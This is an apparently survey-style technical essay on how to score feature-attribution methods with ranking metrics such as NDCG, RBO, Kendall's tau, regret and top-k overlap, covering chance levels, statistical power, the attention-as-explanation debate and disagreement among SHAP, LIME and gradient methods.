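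Even with linear gains, one dominant item can largely determine the score. In the helpfulness example from *reward-lens*, the three largest patching effects were 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. A method that ranked the strongest component first, followed by two with no effect, would have an NDCG@3 of 0.746, while one that missed the strongest component but ranked the other two first and second would have 0.378. This weighting is reasonable if the user wants to find as much of the effect as possible, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a method finds the other components. Top-$k$ overlap is a useful supplement because it counts all three equally.

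Finally, some prompts may have no important items. The ideal DCG is then zero, so NDCG is undefined. *U-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image-segmentation models, sets NDCG to 0 in this case. With that rule, if a fifth of prompts have no important items, a perfect method averages 0.8. Leaving those prompts out is better, as long as the paper reports how many it excluded.

With real-valued effects, exact zeros are rare and the problem is harder to notice. A prompt on which every effect is tiny and mostly noise still has an ideal score of 1, so it counts as much as a prompt with large effects. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) instead divides by a fixed maximum, the DCG of a ranking with a top-grade document (grade 5) in every position. Attribution effects have no natural maximum, but a researcher can sum DCG over all prompts and divide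 by the total ideal DCG, which gives prompts with small effects little influence.

### Scoring methods against retrained models

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, used measured importance to compare methods that identify which artistic styles in the training data contributed to a generated image. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 60 styles, and then again 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. For each of 320 generated images, they measured a style's importance as the drop in a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood when that style was left out.

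Their own method, GUDA, makes the model "unlearn" a style instead of training it again. They compared it with image similarity and with an earlier method that unlearns the generated image and looks for the training images this affects most:

| Method | Top style correct | Mean reciprocal rank | NDCG@3 | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 0.582 | 0.734 | 0.239 |
| Image similarity | 33.8% | 0.467 | 0.672 | 0.117 |
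| Unlearning the generated image | 4.7% | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.147 |

Reciprocal rank here measures how high a method ranks the most important style. The earlier method scores higher than image similarity on Spearman's rho, even though it finds the top style less often than random guessing would. Image similarity scores much higher on the other three metrics. However, the difference in rho is small. The earlier method was also designed for individual training images, so adding up its scores by style may have put it at a disadvantage.

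The gains in this study come from the order of the measured effects, not their size. The most important of $N$ styles has a relevance of $N$, the next has $N - 1$, and so on, and the stated gain for relevance $x$ is $2^x - 1$. Each style therefore counts about twice as much as the next, even if their effects are almost equal. In the ten-item example, method B's NDCG@3 is 0.124 with this formula, 0.675 with the reversed ranks as gains, and 0.074 with the measured effects as gains.

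The published scores also seem to mix two formulas. With 16 styles, a random ordering would average about 0.19 under the stated exponential gain and 0.56 under linear rank gains, so the near-random method's score of 0.588 seems to use linear gains. In a second experiment with ten image classes, a near-random method scored 0.317, which fits the exponential formula. Comparisons within each experiment should still be fair, but NDCG scores from the two experiments probably aren't comparable.

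### Captured effect and regret

Two simpler quantities are closer to what a user gains or loses. Captured effect is the share of the total effect that belongs to the method's top $k$ items. Regret is the effect lost by acting on those items instead of the true top $k$. If $e_i$ is the true effect of the item in the method's position $i$, and $e^*_i$ is the $i$-th largest effect, then

$$\text{captured}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i}, \qquad \text{regret}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^*_i - \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i .$$

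| Items tested | Captured by A | Captured by B | Regret for A | Regret for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3% | 0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 90% | 7% | 0 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 44% | 0.6 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 91% | 74% | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 92% | 96% | 1.2 | 0 |

At a depth of six, method A has only half of method B's top-$k$ overlap, but the three items it misses are together worth just 1.2 more than the three it tests instead. Because regret measures this difference in worth, it is less sensitive than overlap to noise at the cut-off, where items often have similar effects.

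Papers define regret in slightly different ways. *Regret Minimization for Causal Inference on Large Treatment Space* (2020) divides the loss by $k$. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) also divides by $k$, but compares the lists position by position and ignores positions where the method's item is better than the true one. It therefore penalises ordering errors within the top $k$. Swapping items 1 and 2 gives a regret@3 of 0.67 under this definition and 0 under the others.

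Scores guarantee low regret if they are accurate for every item in the method's top $k$ or the true top $k$. *Can the Library Speak?* (2026), on choosing methods for automated theorem proving, gives a regret limit of $2k\epsilon$ when the scores, after some order-preserving rescaling, are within $\epsilon$ of the true value for each of those items. Items in both lists cancel out, so if the lists differ by $r$ items, the limit is $2r\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5 and two wrong items in a top ten, regret can't exceed 2.

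Negative effects can bring the total close to zero and push the captured share above 100%. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative effects to zero before calculating each passage's share, and gives every passage a share of 0 if none has a positive effect. Regret has no denominator, so it doesn't have this problem.

Both quantities assume that effects add up, which is often false inside a neural network. Two attention heads that do the same job may each have almost no effect when removed alone but a large effect when removed together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads selected by their individual effects had a smaller joint effect than heads selected as a set, for every model and set size tested.

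A direct solution is to change all $k$ items at once. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) removes a method's top $k$ passages together and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. This takes only one extra run per method and prompt, but finding the best possible set still requires a search.

The sum of individual effects can differ greatly from their joint effect. *The Answer Is Not the State* tests whether language models that write by gradually filling in masked text can correct a wrong answer after receiving the right evidence. Resetting only the answer gave 46% accuracy, while resetting the whole reasoning path gave 99%. Resetting the reasoning tokens that held 80% of the summed individual effects gave 65%, just over a third of the way from 46% to 99%.

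## What scores arise by chance, and how reliable are differences between methods?

In the ten-item example, method B has an RBO of 0.679 at $p$ = 0.9, only slightly above the average of 0.651 for random orderings of ten items. Its NDCG of 0.586 is below the random average of 0.638. A score from a top-weighted metric is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level. It is also hard to judge a difference between two methods without knowing how much the scores vary from one input to the next.

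### Chance levels

In a random ordering of $n$ items, each of the true top $k$ has a probability of $k/n$ of landing in the first $k$ places. The expected top-$k$ overlap is therefore $k/n$. The expected overlap at any depth $d$ is likewise $d/n$, so for complete lists the expected value of extrapolated RBO is

$$(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{d}{n} + p^n = \frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)} .$$

In a long list, $p^n$ is close to zero, so the RBO expected by chance is about $1/(1-p)$, the average depth the reader reaches, divided by $n$. With $p = 0.9$, this is about $10/n$, the same chance level as top-10 overlap.

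| Items in the list | Chance level of top-3 overlap | Chance level of RBO, $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 144 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The chance level also depends heavily on $p$:

| $p$ | Chance level for ten items | RBO for method A | RBO for method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.960 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0.446 | 0.872 | 0.444 |
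| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| 0.98 | 0.915 | 0.965 | 0.928 |

Method B scores well below chance at $p$ = 0.5, at chance at 0.8, and slightly above chance at 0.9 and 0.98. At $p$ = 0.9, the scores of random orderings have a standard deviation of 0.076, so method B is about 0.4 standard deviations above their average and method A is about 3 above it.

Top-$k$ overlap for random orderings has a standard deviation of $(n-k)/(n\sqrt{n-1})$, which is 0.23 for the top three of ten items. Method B's top-3 overlap of zero is unremarkable, since 29% of random orderings also score zero. Method A has the right top three, which happens in only one random ordering in 120.

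*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which used RBO to compare human and model rankings of 13 texts, notes that RBO has no standard range for interpretation. Scores can be judged against the chance level and the maximum. The study's formula stops at depth 13 without extrapolating, so at $p$ = 0.9 a random ordering would average 0.32 and identical lists would score 0.75. A score of 0.6 would therefore be closer to the maximum than to chance.

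For NDCG, a random ordering puts the average gain $\bar g$ in every position, so

$$E[\text{NDCG}@k] = \frac{\bar g\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{IDCG}@k} .$$

In the ten-item example, $\bar g$ is 2.68, the weights add up to 4.54 and the ideal DCG is 19.08, which gives a chance level of 0.638. At depth 3 the chance level is 0.316, far above method B's 0.074. The chance level depends on how uneven the effects are, so a researcher has to calculate it separately for each input. If the effects are all equal, every ordering scores 1.

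The reciprocal rank of the most important item averages $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)/n$ over random orderings. With the 16 artistic styles that Murata and colleagues used, this is 0.211. The method that unlearns the generated image scored 0.214, so it did no better than chance at ranking the most important style.

### Averages over inputs of different length

Prompts have different numbers of tokens, so methods that score tokens produce lists of different lengths. Suppose a researcher tests two methods on one prompt of 10 tokens and one of 100, using RBO with $p$ = 0.9:

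| | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.651 | 0.100 | 0.376 |
| First method | 0.930 | 0.100 | 0.515 |
| Second method | 0.651 | 0.550 | 0.601 |

The second method has the higher raw mean, but the order reverses if we rescale every score as (score − chance)/(1 − chance), so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The first method then scores 0.80 on the short prompt and 0 on the long one, for a mean of 0.40. The second scores 0 on the short prompt and 0.50 on the long one, for a mean of 0.25.

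Subtracting one method's score from the other's cancels out the chance level but not the range above chance. That range is 0.349 on the short prompt and 0.9 on the long one, so the unscaled average gives the long prompt about 2.6 times as much influence.

Comparing scores between papers is riskier than comparing them within one paper, because the chance levels no longer cancel. A random ordering would average 0.65 in a study with 10-token prompts and 0.10 in one with 100-token prompts. Reporting the average chance level next to each average score would let readers see this difference.

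### Weighted correlations and standardization

Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho, AP correlation, Savage correlation and Vigna's weighted tau all average zero over random orderings. This holds for AP correlation and each direction of weighted tau because only one list's positions determine the weights. If the other list is random, it has an even chance of agreeing on the order of each pair, whatever the pair's weight.

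The average score over random orderings may differ from zero when the weights depend on both lists. In tau-GAP, the weights come from positions in one list and score differences in the other. For three items with effects of 10, 1 and 0, the average tau-GAP over all six orderings is 0.133.

Lombardo studies coefficients in which an item's weight combines its positions in both lists, and a pair's weight is the product of its two items' weights. These coefficients have negative chance levels. When the two lists have different items in first place, they must disagree about the order of those two items, and both items have large weights, so the disagreement counts heavily. For ten items, the average weighted tau is −0.108 with weights based on 1/$r$ and −0.366 with weights based on 1/$r^2$.

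Longer lists can have chance levels even further from zero. For a random ordering of 1,382 films, weighted tau was −0.275 with weights of 1/$r$ and −0.526 with weights of 1/$(r+1)^2$. Someone who took zero to mean "unrelated" would wrongly conclude that the random ordering tended to reverse the true one.

Lombardo passes the coefficient through a function $g$ that makes the average zero and leaves −1 and 1 unchanged. A straight line through those two points would leave every other value unchanged too, so Lombardo uses two quadratic curves that join smoothly at the chance level. Their shape depends on the coefficient's mean, its variance and the part of the variance that comes from values below the mean. For up to ten items, Lombardo calculates these from all possible orderings, and for longer lists estimates them from random samples.

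After standardization, the random film ordering scored 0.001 with weights 1/$r$ and 0.015 with weights 1/$(r+1)^2$. With the latter weights, a weighted version of Spearman's rho rose from −0.715 only to −0.141. Individual random orderings vary, so this value is compatible with an average near zero.

The function $g$ is strictly increasing, so standardization never changes which of two rankings of the same length scores higher under a given coefficient. It leaves ordinary tau and rho unchanged, but it can change the size of differences between weighted scores. Lombardo compared the true film ranking with two others, one from later, simplified ratings and one that moved the last film to first place. With $1/(r+1)^2$ weights, standardization raised their scores from 0.161 and 0.266 to 0.702 and 0.772, which reduced the gap from 0.105 to 0.070. Two methods' averages over several inputs can therefore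 swap order, even though standardization preserves their order on each input.

### A stricter baseline than random shuffling

Two runs of the same attribution method nearly always agree better than two random orderings, so random shuffling is a very weak baseline for judging stability. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a stricter one. They explained the same prediction by the same model five times with SHAP, which fills in absent features from a random sample of data, then tested whether the five explanations differed more than rankings from a model of limited noise.

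Their baseline is the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and generates noisy copies of it:

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,D(\pi,\pi_0)} ,$$

where $D$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. With $q$ = 0 every copy is identical to the original, and as $q$ approaches 1 the copies approach random shuffles. For $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, Hwang and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of copies and calculated the average Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity) between their top threes, and the average of 1 − RBO. The smallest average for each metric became its threshold.

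On a dataset about loan defaults, with a neural network as the model, 49% of pairs of SHAP runs exceeded the Jaccard threshold. The Jaccard distance between two top threes can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the threshold is between 0 and 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three exceeds it. By the Mallows formula, two noisy copies with $q$ = 0.3 have different top threes about 57% of the time, so the SHAP runs were slightly more stable than expected from that amount of noise.

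The 49% is worrying even without a baseline for comparison, because it means that rerunning SHAP changed the set of top three features about half the time. The top feature differed in 43% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues describe their thresholds as reference points rather than significance tests, and they chose values of $q$ that roughly match the variation they observed. A significance test would need a value of $q$ chosen independently of that variation, and a high percentile of the baseline distances instead of the average.

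### Why top-weighted scores need more data

A top-weighted score depends on few items, so it varies more from prompt to prompt. Suppose one method finds each of the true top $k$ items with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, all independently. The difference between their overlaps on one prompt has a variance of (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/$k$ = 0.45/$k$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 353/$k$ prompts, which is 353 for $k$ = 1, 118 for $k$ = 3 and 35 for $k$ = 10. The advantage of a larger $k$ is probably smaller in practice, since a method that misses one important item on a prompt is likely to miss others too.

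Information retrieval researchers call a metric's ability to detect differences between systems its discriminative power, and often measure it as the share of system pairs that differ significantly under the metric. In *Rank-Deviation Quality*, Zhou, Moschitti and Class (2026) instead estimated how often a test would detect a difference with a limited number of queries. They used 5,000 queries and all 66 pairs of 12 systems that rank places such as restaurants and hotels. For each pair and sample size, they drew 300 random sets of queries and recorded the share that gave a significant difference.

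Rank-biased precision shows the price of top-weighting most clearly, because a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first result:

| $p$ | First result's share of the weight in the top five | Median power with 100 queries | Median number of queries for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.165 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.243 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 24% | 0.287 | 450 |

Even at $p$ = 0.9, 100 queries were enough to detect the difference between a typical pair of systems only 29% of the time. The best of the 13 metric settings reached 35%. Many attribution studies use about 100 prompts or fewer, so "no significant difference" may only mean the study was too small.

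The best setting belonged to the metric that Zhou and colleagues were proposing. They warn that its higher power doesn't show that it reflects what users want, and that some of the advantage may arise simply because its scores have fewer ties. An extremely sensitive metric can still favour the wrong method. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, tau strongly favours the method that moves the top ten to the end of the list, so a researcher would need very few prompts to reach the wrong conclusion with great confidence.

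Counting significant differences can also hide errors. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) gives an example in which a cheap set of relevance judgments produced as many significant differences between systems as human judgments did. Ten of those differences were false positives, and the cheap judgments missed ten real ones.

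In another of their tests, which labelled the most commonly retrieved documents as relevant, going from 10 to 30 queries reduced missed differences from 929 to 760 but raised false positives from 36 to 80. More data makes a test more sensitive to errors in the reference as well as to real differences.

### Does it make sense to average these scores?

Comparing two methods usually means comparing their average scores. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that this is often invalid because an average requires an interval scale, on which equal steps in score represent equal steps in the thing measured, as with temperature in Celsius. They argue that reciprocal rank is not an interval scale because dropping from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, as much as dropping from second place to an infinitely low rank.

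In their example with two queries, one system ranks the first relevant document 1st for one query and 4th for the other, while another system ranks it 2nd for both. The first system has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but the second has the better mean position (2 against 2.5). By their criteria, average precision and DCG aren't interval scales either, and rank-biased precision is one only at $p$ = 0.5.

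One proposal is to sort all the scores a metric can produce and replace each with its place in that order, so that the scores are evenly spaced. On TREC data, this changed an average of 25% of decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Precision and recall are interval scales for a single query, but Ferrante and colleagues argue that recall can't safely be averaged across queries. In TREC 8, precision and recall ranked the systems identically on each query. After averaging over queries, tau between the two rankings was only 0.859, because recall divides by the number of relevant documents, which varies between queries. The same problem affects attribution studies in which the number of important items varies between prompts.

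Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that unequal steps are fine if there is an outside reason for the values. A university might pay its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The average salary is meaningful despite the unequal steps, because those are the amounts the university pays. Likewise, if users find a result list half as useful when the first relevant document is second rather than first, reciprocal rank measures usefulness and researchers can average it. Moffat argues that forcing the steps to be equal would distort such a metric.

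In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr answer that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. They also say Moffat overlooks their main concern, which is whether a conclusion still holds after a permissible change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Moffat has the better argument when a metric's values have a clear meaning. For example, an average captured effect of 0.6 means that, on average, the chosen items hold 60% of a prompt's total effect. The 25% of changed decisions isn't strong evidence against the original metrics, because equalizing the steps also changes the penalty for each kind of error. But Ferrante and colleagues' objection is serious for metrics whose values are mostly conventions. An average RBO has a clear meaning only if users stop at each depth with probability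 1 − $p$.

Such conventions can change which method comes first. Overlap and Jaccard similarity put methods in the same order on any one prompt, but their averages ranked different methods first in the earlier example with two prompts.

A simple check is to count the prompts on which each method scores higher. In that example, each method scores higher on one prompt. The count uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences, so it should supplement the average rather than replace it.

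### How to compare two methods

The following procedure works for any of these metrics:

1. **Choose the metric and its settings before seeing any scores.** The settings include the main value of $k$ or $p$, the rule for ties and the treatment of prompts with no important items. The rule for ties is easy to forget, but Corsi and Urbano found that it can change RBO substantially.

2. **Score both methods on the same inputs and subtract.** This removes variation that comes from some inputs being harder than others. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between methods. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 0.126, compared with 0.283 for scores from separate sets of inputs, so the paired design needs only a fifth as many inputs per method.

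3. **Test the mean difference.** A randomization test flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the mean and repeats this thousands of times. The $p$-value is the share of means at least as far from zero as the real one. With five inputs, it can't fall below 2/32 = 0.06, so five are never enough for significance at the 5% level. A bootstrap instead draws inputs at random with replacement, and the middle 95% of the resulting means is a confidence interval.

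4. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** Six methods make 15 pairs. If none of them truly differ and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 54%. McKechnie and colleagues use a randomized version of Tukey's test, which shuffles the scores among all methods on each input and records the largest difference between any two means. A real difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of those largest differences.

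5. **Show the result at several values of $k$ or $p$.** In the ten-item example, the method with the higher overlap depends on $k$, so a researcher who chose $k$ afterwards could report either as the winner. The main value chosen in step 1 should decide the test, while the curve shows readers how much the answer depends on it.

Both tests in step 3 assume the inputs are independent. If 100 prompts come from ten templates, the researcher should resample or flip whole templates. If a method is random, the researcher should average its scores over several runs, without counting the runs as extra inputs. Hwang and colleagues point out that their ten pairs of runs per prediction come from only five runs, so the pairs aren't independent either.

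### How high could a perfect method score?

Noise in the reference ranking keeps even a perfect method from scoring 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, a researcher can measure the reference effects again on different prompts and score the second ranking against the first with the same metric.

In the ten-item example with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect method has an expected tau of 0.67. Two repeat measurements have an expected tau of 0.58 with each other, because both rankings contain noise. If each measurement puts a pair in the right order with probability $c$, that pair's expected contribution is $2c - 1$ for the perfect method and $(2c-1)^2$ for the repeats. Agreement between repeats is therefore a conservative estimate of the highest expected tau a method can reach, and a very good method can exceed that estimate.

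The ceiling also depends on the metric. In this example, top-3 overlap is almost exactly 1 for both a perfect method and a repeat measurement, because the third and fourth effects are far apart. So a tau of 0.6 would be close to the best possible score, while a top-3 overlap of 0.6 would mean the method was making real mistakes. If the third and fourth effects were nearly equal, the ceiling for top-3 overlap would be lower too. Retraining adds similar noise to the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted outputs with those of retrained models.

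When there is no reference, researchers can run each method twice. On the loan data, two SHAP runs disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time. A 45% disagreement rate between SHAP and another method would therefore be little evidence that the methods differ.

Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not consistent bias. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of SHAP that fills in absent features from 100 cluster averages instead of 100 random rows. Its explanations barely changed between runs, but on the loan data, 78% to 90% of them had a different top three from explanations based on the full training set, depending on the model. A reference ranking with a consistent bias would look just as reliable when repeated, and a method that avoided the bias would score lower.

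## Does the metric change the verdict on methods that score input features?

Changing the metric often changes how similar two explanations look. There is much less evidence that it changes which method comes closest to the features' true importance, partly because few studies have a reference ranking to test against.

### The dispute over attention

Many language models have an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a prediction. Researchers often displayed these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. For each text, they calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each of two other scores for the same words: the size of the gradient, and the change in the output when the word is left out.

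The mean correlations were low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out, depending on the dataset and class. For film reviews, the mean was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out.

Jain and Wallace concede that unimportant words may add noise to tau and lower it artificially. They give two reasons to doubt that noise fully explains the low correlations with attention. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, although noise should affect that correlation too. Second, when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that averages the words, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores rose by about 0.375.

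These are good reasons to think the low correlations aren't just noise, but they don't show whether attention finds the most important words. The average film review has 179 words, so only 11% of word pairs include at least one of the top ten. Attention could get a tau of 0.37 by ranking the top ten perfectly and the tail with a tau of 0.29, or by putting the top ten last, in reverse order, and ranking the tail with a tau of 0.54. Jain and Wallace accept that agreement may be strong only for the top $k$ words, but they note that measuring this would require choosing $k$ and then comparing lists with different members.

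A top-weighted metric could weaken their argument from correlations, but part of their case doesn't depend on any ranking metric. They shuffled the attention weights, which in one negative film review changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and often found them.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether other attribution methods would pass the same test. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, on five datasets and two kinds of model: a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained each model three times and explained 500 predictions per dataset each time. The mean values of tau for film reviews show the main result:

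| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.219 | 0.182 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.654 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | 0.733 | 0.143 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.702 | 0.109 |
| Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.941 | 0.550 |

On the BiLSTM, attention agrees least with the other methods, as Jain and Wallace would expect. On DistilBERT, attention agrees with Integrated Gradients better than LIME does, so a test that rejects attention on that basis would also have to reject LIME. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, barely agree. In both columns, agreement is highest between Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which Grad-SHAP builds on.

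Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, for two reasons. First, tau can be low even when explanations look alike. In a sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between methods was 0.01. A top-weighted metric could fix this problem. Second, agreement between methods doesn't show that they are correct, since there may be no single ideal ranking, and no choice of metric can fix that.

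As an alternative, they suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. But a faithful explanation can fail this check if the model made its prediction for unintuitive reasons. An earlier workshop version, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), recommended only the diagnostic tests, which seems safer.

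Jukić and colleagues responded in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2023) that the problem was the use of ranks, and that Pearson's correlation between the scores was a better measure of agreement. Pearson's correlation gives little weight to the order of near-zero scores. Suppose methods A and B in the ten-item example each use the list of true effects as their scores, giving 10 to their first item, 8 to their second, and so on. Pearson's correlation with the true effects is then 0.996 for method A and −0.324 for method B, which reverses the verdict from Spearman's rho.

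It is less clear how much this helps with real explanations. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave similar results to tau, but don't give the figures. Pearson's correlation can also depend almost entirely on one very large score.

Another response is to compare only the top $k$ words. Neely and colleagues doubt that one value of $k$ can suit every model and dataset. They cite work by Treviso and Martins, where letting a sparse attention mechanism choose the number of words for each text conveyed the reasons for decisions better than using a fixed 5 or 10. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* also chooses $k$ separately for each input. Varying $k$ makes sense if some predictions depend on two words and others on ten, but the agreement expected by chance then varies between inputs, which makes scores harder to average.

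### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned what data scientists told them about disagreement into six measures. Four use only the top $k$ features. The other two use any set of features the user chooses, and in the experiments on tables and text that set was all of them. The next table applies the measures to the ten-item example with $k$ = 3, assuming both methods get every sign right:

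| Measure | What it calculates | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-$k$ overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ places with the same feature in both lists | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that the lists have in common with the same sign | 1 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ places with the same feature and sign | 1 | 0 |
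| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho | 0.321 | 0.673 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.533 | 0.800 |

Rank agreement is very strict. If a method puts item 10 first and keeps the rest in the correct order, its top five are 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Feature agreement is 0.8 because four of the true top five are there. Rank agreement is 0 because each of those four is one place too low.

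This strictness explains some of Krishna and colleagues' results. For the neural network trained on the seven COMPAS features, with $k$ = 5, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. But any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Random rankings average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore look strong and a rank agreement of 0.3 would look weak, although only the rank agreement is better than chance.

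The measures were more consistent about which methods resemble each other. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input. Methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern held across the measures, values of $k$ and types of model, although switching to a top-$k$ measure changed the amount of agreement.

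Disagreement was worse on text. Krishna and colleagues explained an LSTM's classifications of news sentences and compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient times input, which had disagreed on COMPAS.

On images, the choice of items to rank seemed to matter more than the choice of metric. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels, which are regions of an image, and all six measures of their agreement were between 0.82 and 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which are gradient methods, scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. This isn't a controlled comparison because the pairs of methods differ, but neighbouring pixels can easily swap places in a ranking without changing which part of the image it highlights.

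None of the six measures shows which method is right, so a data scientist who measures disagreement precisely still needs other evidence to resolve it. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two, compared with 7% for gradient times input. The reasons they gave most often were the theory behind a method, its publication date and their own intuition about the defendant.

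### Tests against known importance

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) provides such evidence by generating data from known formulas. Each dataset has 20 features, but only the first five or six affect the outcome, and the formula gives the importance of every feature for every row. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods on the rows it classified correctly. Katakam ran the procedure four times, with new data and a new network each time.

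Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by each feature's distance from its average. It first filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varies consistently across the training data. AGOP-IxG had the highest Spearman correlation with the true importance on all three datasets, but not always the highest top-$k$ overlap. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the four runs for AGOP-IxG and its closest rival:

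| Dataset | Method | Spearman's rho | Top-$k$ overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 ± 0.027 | 0.895 ± 0.040 |
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 ± 0.041 | 0.915 ± 0.051 |
| Sparse nonlinear | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.514 ± 0.012 |
| Sparse nonlinear | SHAP | 0.511 ± 0.004 | 0.515 ± 0.004 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 ± 0.004 | 0.521 ± 0.003 |
| Interaction | SHAP | 0.466 ± 0.004 | 0.478 ± 0.007 |

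The top-ranked method depends on the metric for two datasets, but the leads are small enough to treat as ties. On the linear data, AGOP-IxG leads by 0.011 in Spearman's rho and LIME leads by 0.020 in overlap. On the sparse data, AGOP-IxG leads by 0.005 in rho and SHAP leads by 0.001 in overlap. Both overlap leads are well within one standard deviation. Katakam reports no significance tests, and with four runs a randomization test can't give a $p$-value below 0.125. On the interaction data, where the gap is large, AGOP-IxG leads on both metrics.

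The two metrics also agree about nearly everything else. Five methods make ten pairs on each dataset, and the metrics order 27 of the 30 pairs the same way. The remaining pair is Integrated Gradients and plain gradient times input on the interaction data, where the two methods differ by 0.001 on one metric and 0.004 on the other.

This benchmark was unlikely to produce a reversal. Its lists are short, and the features that don't matter all have a true importance of exactly zero, so they are tied in the reference ranking. With the usual treatment of ties, the order a method gives them has no effect on Spearman's rho, so the tail doesn't add the noise that distorts full-list correlations elsewhere.

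The ties also make methods look less accurate than they are. On the linear data, a method that ranked the five important features perfectly and gave the others slightly different scores would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.76. On the sparse data, only two or three features affect each class. If the reference measures importance for the predicted class, as it does on the linear data, the remaining places in the "true" top five go to features with no importance for that class. A method that found the important features and ranked the rest at random would then have an expected overlap of 0.50 or 0.65, depending on the class. Most of the difference between SHAP's 0.515 and a perfect score may therefore not be due to mistakes.

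A different kind of test changed the order more. On two real datasets, Katakam averaged each method's scores into one overall ranking, replaced the top features with their average values, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other. LIME came first on that second dataset, though it had been last on both nonlinear synthetic ones. However, the differences were at most 0.010 on a measure with values of about 0.4. This test also evaluates an average ranking, while the tests on synthetic data evaluate the explanation of each row.

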